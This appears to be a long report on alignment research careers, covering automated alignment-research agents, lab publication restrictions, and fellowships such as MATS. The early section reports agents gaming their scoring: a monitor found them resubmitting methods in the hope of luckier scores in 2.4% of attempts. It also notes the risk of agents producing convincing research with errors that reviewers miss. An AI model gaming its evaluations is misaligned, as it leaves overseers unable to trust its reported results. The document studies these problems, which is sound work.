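Work with quick, measurable results is also the easiest to hand over to AI systems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) describes nine AI agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Scores ran from 0, for a model no better than its weak supervisor, to 1, for a model as good as one trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model at Anthropic, the improvement was within the margin of error.

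Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on post-training that August. They chose ten failures that public tests can score, including flattery, deception and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. Five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

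For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a method that improved results on one test but not another scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

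For all ten failures, the best methods beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it less likely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the winning methods came from those attempts.

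For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents found a better method for all seven failures the researchers attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor, and a human researcher cost $150.

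Chen and colleagues also had an agent create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had optimised for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that the agent could replace Anthropic's alignment training. They also didn't check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study needs independent replication too, because Anthropic ran it on its own models.

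#### Will automation free people for slower work?

Wen and colleagues argue that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on "vaguer, riskier bets" that need human judgement. They hope that agents will take over the measurable work so that people can move to these bets. This is close to the division of labour that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended, with agents doing the work that is easy to score.

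Automated research could also change what counts as a good career move. If an agent can produce a usable post-training result overnight, a human's eight results a year become less impressive, and employers may look for other evidence of ability. The post-training researcher in the worked example would then have a smaller advantage. Agents might also speed up theorists by helping with proofs, which Bowkis and colleagues class as tasks with clear criteria for success. But choosing the right definition to prove things about takes judgement, and that part of agent foundations has taken longest.

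Making failures easier to fix can also increase demand for the work. A lab that can easily fix ten measured failures may want to fix a hundred, which requires people to write tests for the other ninety. Wen and colleagues expect the shortage in alignment research to move from running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. That work is harder than adjusting a training run, but it still produces scores quickly, so people freed by automation might move into it and never reach theory. The agents also stayed close to what people had already published. On flattery, 98% of their methods used variations of one known approach.

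Early signs point towards more effort on measurable problems. Both agent studies came partly out of Anthropic's fellowship for newcomers, as did an earlier project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which automated the repair of flattery, political bias and some ways of getting around a model's rules. This pattern may not last, because these are three projects at one company and people had to build the tools before anyone could benefit from them. None of the three teams measured what researchers did with the time they saved.

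Bowkis and colleagues see a further danger in relying on agents. People often misjudge which research directions deserve resources, and correct answers are hard to recognise. Agents trained to produce convincing research will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues expect a related problem, because some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Testing a fix would then take many long runs instead of 30 minutes, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. People studying those failures would share some of the theorist's difficulty in showing progress at a yearly review, even though their work is experimental.

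## Publication and professional standing

People who have never worked with a researcher usually judge them by their published work. A university hiring committee or a grant-maker can read a paper, see who co-wrote it and check how many later papers cite it. Publication therefore affects how easily a researcher can change employers. This favours empirical work, because experiments on language models suit the large machine learning conferences much better than agent foundations does. But companies treat many of the post-training methods behind their products as trade secrets, so a researcher who joins a product-facing team may stop publishing.

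### Where each kind of work appears

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. A few reviewers read each submission, often with only weeks to judge several papers outside their specialty. They can quickly assess a method that cuts a model's rate of flattery from 40% to 25%, because the paper gives both scores and compares them with earlier methods. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of the safety papers at ten conferences used some kind of automated measurement. Only about 1% studied people, so a debate experiment with human judges would be unusual there.

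Researchers in agent foundations mostly write for the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and for workshops, small meetings that often accept short or unfinished papers. MIRI's paper on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that doesn't resist being corrected or switched off, appeared in 2015 at a workshop attached to a large AI conference. Agent foundations made up 0.6% of conference papers on safety in 2025, partly because its researchers choose to publish elsewhere.

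Forums suit theoretical alignment work in some ways. A theorist can post a definition that doesn't quite work and get objections within days from the few people who understand the problem. A conference would probably reject the same post, and its reviewers might not know the subject. But university departments usually give forum posts little credit, even if the discussion under them is good. A theorist who may want a university job later may have to rewrite the idea for a journal, in different language, and explain at more length why the problem matters. By contrast, a post-training researcher's ordinary write-up is already close to what conferences accept.

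Theorists of scalable oversight have an easier time publishing. They can state a result about debate as a theorem in complexity theory or game theory, and both fields have conferences and reviewers who can check a proof. Producing the theorem is probably harder for them than publishing it.

A conference paper also distinguishes its author less than it used to. By Silva and Oduro's count, NeurIPS, the largest of the ten conferences, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. An employer choosing among many applicants who each have one accepted paper has to look at something else, such as how many people read the paper or who recommends the applicant.

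### Company papers attract more citations

On that measure, researchers at frontier labs do very well. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by searching titles and abstracts in a large open database for terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and adding papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort these into eight categories.

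Credit for each paper was divided among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. The table's figures cover all generative AI papers, not only those on safety.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
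| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The universities also wrote more safety papers than the companies, 438 against 255 after dividing the credit. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. A growing share of the companies' safety papers were about alignment and testing.

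These figures don't show that a researcher's next paper would get more citations if they moved to a lab, because labs hire people who are already well known and papers about widely used models attract citations. After Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic, a company paper still had roughly 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. They didn't control for the authors' earlier records, the computing power behind the work or the fame of the company's products.

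#### What counts as alignment

Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include post-training methods such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. They instructed the model that classified papers to include work on making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", as well as on preventing deception. A paper on making a chatbot more useful could therefore count as alignment research. Their finding that companies increasingly work on alignment could simply mean that the companies are doing more post-training.

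The search terms also excluded most theory papers before sorting. A paper on whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals wouldn't need to mention GPT, so it would never enter the sample. None of the eight categories covers agent foundations or scalable oversight. The study is good evidence that empirical safety papers from labs attract attention, but it can't show whether a theorist would gain or lose standing by joining a lab.

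Strauss and colleagues' sample also omits the best-known paper on post-training, the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. They found an earlier version in their data with no citations attached. Adding the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total by about 73%, from 17,709 to roughly 30,700, so the table understates the company's lead. Most OpenAI papers receive far fewer citations, which shows how uneven the rewards are.

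### What the labs let researchers publish

The InstructGPT team published its training method in 2022. A year later, OpenAI left details of the training data and method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. A researcher doing the InstructGPT team's job on a current model probably could not publish a comparable paper, though they might accept this because they agree with Anthropic's reason. MIRI, which sold no products, also announced in 2018 that it would keep much of its new research private by default.

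The most detailed account of a lab's internal publication rules comes from the Financial Times's April 2025 investigation of Google DeepMind. The newspaper found that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and that researchers needed several approvals before they could publish (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). It had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*).

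All these accounts rest on the same newspaper article, so they don't confirm one another. Strauss and colleagues offer some independent support. They found that Google DeepMind published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall among the institutions they compared. They suggest that secrecy and the lab's new responsibility for the Gemini models may both be causes. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such embargo, also published notably less in their data. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study accepted 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023. Part of the fall may therefore come from gaps in the database Strauss and colleagues used.

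Even a six-month delay in publication can hurt someone looking for a job. A doctoral student who finishes a project at a lab in June may have nothing public to show universities that autumn, and another group may publish the same idea first. The delay hurts an established researcher much less, because they already have published papers to show.

#### Are safety teams treated differently?

Labs publish a good deal of their safety research, such as OpenAI's work on weak supervisors and Anthropic's on automated alignment researchers. A lab safety researcher can therefore often keep a publication record that a colleague in product post-training can't.

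The reported restrictions at Google DeepMind suggest a limit to this freedom. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety researchers regularly produce both kinds of result when they test their employer's models for deception and try to get around the safeguards of competitors' models to see whether a problem is general. A lab could encourage its safety team to publish methods and still block an embarrassing finding obtained with them.

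How often this happens is unknown, because outsiders rarely hear about a paper that a company has stopped. Researchers outside the labs can face the same problem. Strauss and colleagues point out that academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight limits on access, and that the company must approve publications. Researchers who work only with open-weight models don't need this approval.

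Publishing successful work may not guarantee that a researcher can keep working on the same subject either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that the company had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. These researchers would have little trouble finding another job, but they had less control over what they worked on at the company.

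### How much pay scientists give up to publish

Economists have studied how much salary scientists will give up for the freedom to publish, mostly in biology. Comparing salaries at firms that allow publication with salaries at firms that forbid it can give the wrong answer. Suppose Ada, an outstanding biologist, is offered $100,000 by a secretive firm and $90,000 by an open one. Ben, who is less accomplished, is offered $70,000 and $60,000 by the same firms. If Ada takes the open job and Ben the secretive one, the open firm appears to pay $20,000 more, although each of them would earn $10,000 less there.

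In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received before choosing one. Offers that allowed more science paid less. This held even among jobs outside universities, but only when he compared offers made to the same person.

Differences between people can also make the sacrifice look too large. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* found that the pay gap between universities and industry narrowed from 28% to 13% after allowing for scientists' characteristics and their own choice of sector. In alignment, too, non-profit and lab salaries are a poor guide to the offers that any one researcher could get.

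Scientists also differ in how much they want to publish. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Students who preferred a career in industry had a weaker "taste for science", which includes wanting independence, publications and recognition from peers. They cared more about salary, access to resources and work close to a finished product.

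*The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, reports a separate survey of 1,400 junior life scientists. The survey asked for the lowest salary each person would accept from firms that differed only in whether they allowed publication. The difference between the two salaries, which is the price of giving up publishing, varied widely. Some scientists seemed to regard writing papers as a burden, while more able scientists tended to ask for more money to give up publishing because they cared more about it. A firm that hires people who don't mind secrecy can therefore save on salaries, but may end up with less able staff.

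#### What carries over to alignment

The finding about self-selection probably carries over to post-training jobs. They offer high pay, computing power and work close to a product, which is roughly what Roach and Sauermann's industry-minded students wanted. Many people on these teams may never have cared much about papers, so a ban on publishing would not deter them. In that case the ban would affect who joins more than how many join.

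Stern's biologists had to accept less money to do more science, but an experimenter who leaves a university for a lab safety team can get a higher salary, more compute and, judging by Strauss and colleagues' figures, more readers. The trade-off between pay and publication arises mainly between teams at the same lab, when someone moves from safety to a product-facing team and stops publishing.

Anthropic's salary ranges for alignment and production post-training jobs were the same in March 2026. If researchers valued publication highly and the jobs were otherwise equal, labs would have to pay more on product teams, which publish less. Applicants may not have valued publishing highly, or the production job may have had other attractions, such as credit for a model that millions of people use. Anthropic could also have made up the difference in shares. Its reinforcement learning jobs pay more,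 which may partly compensate researchers for not publishing.

In OpenAI's later advertisements, the midpoint of the pay range for the October post-training job was $92,500 above the midpoint for the August alignment job. On the rough assumption that the two jobs differed only in pay and freedom to publish, anyone willing to give up that freedom for less than $92,500 a year would choose post-training. Nobody has asked alignment researchers how much extra pay they would need. Biologists' answers can't be used instead, since salaries at frontier labs are so much higher. Some alignment researchers would also prefer to keep certain results private, and they might accept the restriction for no extra pay, or even for lower pay.

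Sauermann and Roach found that how much money people want for giving up publishing depends partly on why they publish. Someone who publishes to get a better job later may accept another signal of ability in place of a paper, but a promotion won't make up for not publishing if the person wants everyone to have the result. Theorists who hope that others will build on a definition are probably closer to the second type, and would lose more in a job that doesn't let them publish than their salary suggests.

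### Standing without a paper

Work on a released model is the best-known substitute for a publication record. A researcher who ran reinforcement learning for a popular chatbot can name the product, and an interviewer at another lab will know how hard the work was. Companies often list contributors in a release's technical report and system card (a document on the model's abilities and risks). Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their sample, so this kind of credit doesn't appear in their citation figures.

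A name on a contributor list proves little by itself. The list may include hundreds of people, and a reader can't tell whether someone designed the reward model or fixed a minor fault in the data. Former employees often can't explain their contribution in detail because they are still bound by confidentiality. Interviews partly make up for this, because an applicant can do well in a programming test without having published anything.

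References can partly make up for a lack of publications. A respected colleague can confirm that someone solved a difficult problem without describing the solution. Staff at frontier labs have many possible referees, including former colleagues who now work at other companies. A researcher with no papers for four years may therefore be easy for another lab to hire. A university committee that wants to read the work and has no contacts at the lab has much less evidence to judge by.

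A long spell in product post-training can leave a researcher without recent papers, which makes it easier to stay in that work than to return to slower research. Suppose two researchers with equally good doctorates join the same lab, one on the safety team and one on a product team. After four years, the first has six papers and the second has worked on five releases. Both can probably find a job at another lab, but only the first has an up-to-date publication record for a university job or a research grant. The second may want to return to slower research but still choose another lab, because that is where their reputation counts. Funders could make the return easier by accepting a research proposal and a confidential reference in place of recent papers.

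References also matter in agent foundations, where few people can judge the work. A strong forum post may persuade one of them to recommend its author to a specialist funder, which gives people without a doctorate a way into the field. But with so few possible referees, one discouraging opinion also counts for more. If a referee leaves the field or an organisation closes its research programme, as MIRI did with its technical programme, the theorist may have to explain years of work to people who have never heard of the problem.

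## Fellowships and first jobs

Newcomers can get a first paper and a well-known referee from a fellowship, which pays them to do a research project under an experienced mentor. MATS, with offices in Berkeley and London, is probably the largest fellowship in alignment. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. The usual steps are an application, a mentored project of about twelve weeks, a longer extension and then a job. Quick work has an advantage at nearly every step, for different reasons.

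### Applying

Many applicants start with an introductory course, such as the online ones from BlueDot Impact. Those who then complete an application to MATS's mentors have about a 7% chance of a place, according to Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, in a January 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Applicants to some mentors take a timed programming test, while applicants to others do a sample research task. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend about ten hours investigating a model and then present what they found.

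In ten hours, an applicant can learn something about a small model. A mentor in agent foundations could ask for a proof or a critique of a published definition, but would learn more about the applicant's mathematics than about their ability to choose a problem worth several years of work.

MATS doesn't require credentials. Kidd said that the median fellow was 27, about 20% had no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already had a doctorate. But he advised applicants to have good research to show and a strong reference from someone important in the field. Someone who has spent two years on an unfinished theoretical idea may have neither.

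### Finding a mentor

MATS chooses its mentors before fellows choose among them, which limits the subjects on offer. Kidd said a committee of experts rates prospective mentors. MATS adds some of its own choices for variety, because it thinks the committee may be biased in some ways. In an interview with podcaster Jacob Haimes, Kidd said he had filled the committee with the kind of experts Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, would consult about its own grants. Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors to suit its funder. Kidd denied this, saying that Coefficient Giving now trusts MATS's process and that other funders had been choosier about which research they would support.

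Even an independent committee would have few theorists to pick from. If each of the eight agent foundations researchers in McAleese's count took two fellows a year, they could offer 16 places, while MATS has averaged about 140 participants a year. Supervising 16 fellows would also take the eight away from their own research. MATS has a theory track that covers agent foundations, and Wentworth has been one of the programme's mentors, but the track can't grow much faster than the number of senior theorists willing to teach.

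### Twelve weeks, then an extension

During the main programme, MATS gives each fellow $1,250 a week to live on, housing or help with housing costs, and up to $2,000 a week of compute. A research manager helps plan the project and keep it moving. The cohort that began on 28 September 2026 has only ten weeks, according to MATS's call for applications. Kidd said most fellows spend far less than their compute budget, so for them the main limit is time.

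Fellows need to finish something by the end of the program. Kidd warned that competition for jobs is so intense that a place at MATS often won't get someone hired unless they have also produced strong work. In the invented example of the two researchers, the experimenter was far more likely than the theorist to have a result after twelve weeks. A theory fellow can publish a partial argument instead, and employers who know the field may value it. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication in MATS's 2024 alumni survey.

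The extension helps slow projects most. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS accepts over 80% of them. Even with an extra year, the theorist in the invented example would have only about a 12% chance of a result, but might make enough partial progress to support a grant application.

In a review of its spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that most of the fellows who stayed on were aiming for a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of anyone succeeding. Anthropic has hired fellows from other cohorts, including Nina Panickssery from summer 2023, so the review may have come too early in people's job searches to show how many would be hired. It also doesn't show which teams these fellows hoped to join, or whether pay, compute or the work itself attracted them.

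### Which researchers employers want

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which yams, Jones and colleagues wrote for MATS, draws on interviews in early 2024 with 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and other experts. It describes three types of researcher. Iterators, such as Nanda, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, use theoretical ideas to open up new lines of experimental work. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

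| Employer or funder | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Lab safety teams wanted experienced Iterators because they had a large backlog of experiments. Most small organisations had grown around one Connector's idea and saw little use for a second Connector. Funders told the interviewers they would rather support independent researchers on a few promising directions than on many speculative new ones. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they rated Connectors more highly than the labs or small organisations did.

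Connectors, as yams and colleagues define them, can usually design and run experiments as well as do theory. Someone in agent foundations who doesn't run experiments would presumably be even harder to place.

yams and colleagues concluded that programmes like MATS were attracting more inexperienced Connectors than the job market could absorb. This matters for the argument about career incentives. If more newcomers want conceptual work than anyone will hire, a lack of interest can't be the whole reason so few people do it. Some of those who switched to experiments probably did so to get any job at all, and pay may have had little to do with it.

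But employers may have had good reasons for their preference. One interviewee complained that plenty of people had ideas but few of the ideas were good. Beginners can run useful experiments long before they can propose useful research agendas. Low demand for inexperienced Connectors therefore doesn't show that the field undervalues theory.

#### What changed by the end of 2025

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators. Their main difficulty was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, so they tended to hire people who needed little supervision. They trusted a recommendation from a respected researcher who had worked with the candidate more than any other evidence, so a mentor's reference is one of the most valuable things a fellow can get from a fellowship.

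Some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let organisations screen four to five times as many candidates. Shorter trials would make it even harder for theorists to show their ability, since four weeks may barely be enough to understand the problem.

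Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over the routine running of experiments. If they are right, finding a good new question could become a better way into a job than answering existing ones quickly. However, in January 2026 Kidd expected Amplifiers to be in the greatest demand within a year or two, so a newcomer who trains for either forecast is taking a risk. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

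The interviews also help explain how fellows might reach post-training. MATS distinguishes between safety research and implementation at frontier labs. Implementation means building safety measures into the models a lab releases without making them worse at coding or following instructions, which is close to the work of a product-facing post-training team. Labs fill implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the lab's systems, so a fellow is more likely to enter a lab through safety research. A fellow who later joins a product-facing post-training team will probably do so through an internal transfer.

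This applies only to people who take fellowships. Fellowship records don't include a software engineer who joins a lab's post-training team directly from another technology company.

### Where MATS alumni went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those alumni.

| Current work | Share of the 72 respondents |
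| --- | --- |
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% |
| Job or internship in AI capabilities | 1.4% |

Of the former MATS fellows who responded to the survey, 78% were doing alignment research and one was working on capabilities. Since the programme, 54% had got past the first round of interviews for a job. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Almost half of the fellows (49%) said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could easily recognise.

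The large independent group is harder to interpret because some of these people may have chosen independence to work on a slow problem, while others may not have found a job. One alumnus told MATS that they had spent years applying for safety jobs and found living on short-term grants too stressful. MATS didn't break the group down by subject.

A fuller copy of the MATS report lists three alumni who chose the capabilities category. Two worked on pre-training at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment, and the third worked with start-ups at an incubator. Two of the three replied too late to be counted in the published percentages. Adding them would raise the capabilities share to about 4%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because other alumni had also replied late.

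None of the three described their work as post-training, but a fellow who used RLHF to improve a chatbot could easily have chosen "alignment". MATS explained that people on lab safety teams generally chose "alignment" and some also chose "capabilities". The 1.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many alumni do product post-training.

About 85 alumni didn't reply to the survey, and their jobs could also change the estimate. If 10% of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%, and if 30% did, it would be about 17%. Alumni who had stayed in the field and felt grateful to MATS were probably more likely to reply, but nobody knows by how much.

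#### Figures from 2026

In a 2026 announcement, MATS said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Kidd added that this figure included independent researchers with grants. By September, MATS was giving a figure of 75% for alignment, transparency and security. The two figures may cover different groups of alumni and different fields, so the drop doesn't show that people are leaving.

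MATS names the organisations that have hired its alumni, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center. It doesn't say how many each one hired, and its 75% figure combines all research tracks, so these figures can't show whether empirical fellows went to labs more often than theory fellows.

A list of employers is also a poor guide to what people work on. MATS's profiles include Naci Cankaya, who works at MIRI on ways to verify international agreements about AI, not on agent foundations. Dan Valentine works on alignment at Anthropic, including scalable oversight, but the two alumni in pre-training joined the same company, and it would be a mistake to count them as working on alignment.

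Better data may come from MATS, which advertised in 2026 for an *Impact Analyst* to clean up its historical records and work out which factors predict the best outcomes. The analyst would also try to estimate how much difference MATS had made, which counts of successful alumni can't show.

### Anthropic's fellowship

A lab can also run its own fellowship and hire from it. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, according to Anthropic. Fellows work for four months on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic staff propose the projects, and fellows aim to produce a public result such as a paper. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety.

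If 150 of the 200 fellows have finished, more than 50 have joined Anthropic. That would be more than McAleese's 2025 estimate of Anthropic's whole safety staff, and would make the fellowship a major source of recruits.

Earlier figures counted job offers. An Anthropic advertisement that was online in January 2026 reported that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, from June, gave a range of 25 to 50% across previous cohorts. The figures cover different groups, so subtracting the number who joined from the number with offers wouldn't show how many turned Anthropic down.

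The design of Anthropic's fellowship programme suits quick work. An early version lasted about two months, with four more offered depending on the fellow's progress and performance. A fellow whose first idea failed in those two months could have been in a weak position to get the extension, even if the idea was worth trying. The current version guarantees four months, which gives fellows more time to recover from a slow start. Scalable oversight is among the subjects, but Anthropic wants empirical projects, so a fellow could run debate experiments but would probably have to go elsewhere to prove theorems about debate.

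The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* adds that fellows mainly use open-source models and publicly available services. They therefore get limited experience with the internal systems that a lab's implementation staff need to know. This fits what MATS heard from employers, since the fellowship prepares people more directly for safety research than for product work.

That may be changing. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, which advertises places starting in January 2027, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems alongside safety and security. The new tracks could lead newcomers directly into the post-training jobs with Anthropic's highest advertised pay, although a reinforcement learning fellow might also study a safety problem. Anthropic's 35% figure counts people who joined to work on safety, so it could leave out anyone hired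 for a product team.

### Beginners' courses and theory

BlueDot tracked people who were much earlier in their careers when they took its 2022 alignment course. Of the 342 people it accepted, 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety, judging by their applications. In 2024, BlueDot used online profiles and a survey to count how many were working on AI safety roughly full-time, and found 123 (36%).

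BlueDot doesn't claim credit for all 105 additional people. When they applied, 85 of them already wanted to work on AI safety, so many would probably have entered the field anyway. The other 20 had not mentioned such plans, and BlueDot thinks most of them would be doing something else without the course. The estimate relies partly on what alumni said about their motives, and BlueDot had no comparison group of similar people who didn't take the course. It also counted AI safety as a single category, so the 105 could include people in policy, interpretability or product-facing post-training.

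There is even less data on outcomes for theorists, because MATS reports no separate figure for its theory track. PIBBSS, another fellowship that Kidd recommends, brings in people from subjects such as biology, physics and philosophy, but its fellows don't all do theory. MATS publishes career histories that give some idea of where theorists can go, although it presumably picked people with good things to say about the program.

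Thomas Larsen was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, before he joined MATS. Wentworth mentored him in 2022, and Nate Soares of MIRI mentored him the following winter. He worked at MIRI, left to found an AI policy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Like Alice, a character Wentworth invented, Larsen left theory for governance.

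Johannes Treutlein, another participant from 2022, co-wrote a conceptual paper about the risks of models that predict the future and another on rules that encourage honest predictions. He started a doctorate in computer science and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how models change during training and now runs Timaeus, a research organisation that studies this using a mathematical theory of learning.

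None of the three went into product post-training. Someone with theoretical interests could go into policy, alignment research at a lab or a new organisation, so it is risky to assume that people who leave theory join the teams behind chatbots.

Someone can also leave theory intending to return. One respondent to the 2024 survey was trying to work out how to break neural networks into understandable parts. They hoped this would eventually make proper research on agent foundations possible, which alignment research could then build on. A survey would correctly classify this person as an interpretability researcher but would not show why they chose that work.

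### What alumni surveys would need to ask

Fellowships mostly report their alumni's employers or broad fields. This data can show that people moved into labs, but not that they moved into product-facing post-training. For example, a fellow could join a lab's safety team in 2024 and transfer in 2026 to a team that prepares models for release. Their employer would be the same, and they might still describe their work as alignment.

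Looking people up online wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic gives many of its researchers the title "Member of Technical Staff". One respondent to the MATS survey was about to take that title to study deliberately misaligned models, but someone training the next version of Claude could have it too. Programmes need to ask alumni directly, with a question such as:

"Over the past six months, roughly what percentage of your working time did you spend on each of these?"

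- Training or improving a model that your employer plans to release
- Experiments on alignment, interpretability or oversight that were not for a particular release
- Theory of scalable oversight
- Agent foundations
- Other research
- Work other than research

Percentages are better than a single choice because some people do both safety and product work. The first category is still somewhat ambiguous, since a lab safety team may test its methods on a model before release. A second question could ask whether the company judges the respondent's team mainly by the model's performance or by the team's research findings.

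A programme should ask people the same questions when they apply, when they finish and then every year for about five years. Without the answers from the application stage, it couldn't distinguish a theorist who moved to post-training from an engineer who had always wanted to work there. Five years is longer than the usual vesting period for a first grant of shares.

A single fellowship probably couldn't answer the question for theorists. If half of the 446 people who had gone through MATS by January 2026 replied to a survey, and 5% of those had started in theory, the sample would include about 11 theorists. If two of them had moved into product post-training, the share would be 18%, but one different career choice would change it by nine percentage points. Several programmes would have to ask the same questions, follow up with people who don't reply, and combine their results. An independent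 organisation could hold the individual answers, since staff at a lab may not want a former mentor or their employer to know how they divide their time.

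## Incentives or conviction: why researchers say they moved

Fellowship records can show that a theorist joined a lab, but not why. Some researchers have explained their moves in public, and their reasons help distinguish between four explanations of why so few people work on slower agendas.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Labs offer better terms | People who still believe in theory leave it for pay, compute or security, and fewer leave if theory jobs offer the same |
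| Theory is too slow | People lose hope before they leave, even if their funding is secure, and some go into policy instead of post-training |
| Post-training matters most | People choose post-training even when another alignment job pays as well |
| Theory has no jobs | People look for theory posts, fail to get one and take something else |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A theorist whose grant runs out might apply to a lab because no theory job is open, get used to the salary, and come to think that post-training matters more than theory. Counting moves doesn't separate these explanations, but knowing what people believed before they moved and what other offers they had can help.

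### MIRI's loss of hope

MIRI published its reasons as its views changed, so its history shows whether the beliefs or the job losses came first. According to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then moved its main effort in 2017 to new projects that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this newer research had "largely failed". He and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size over the next two years.

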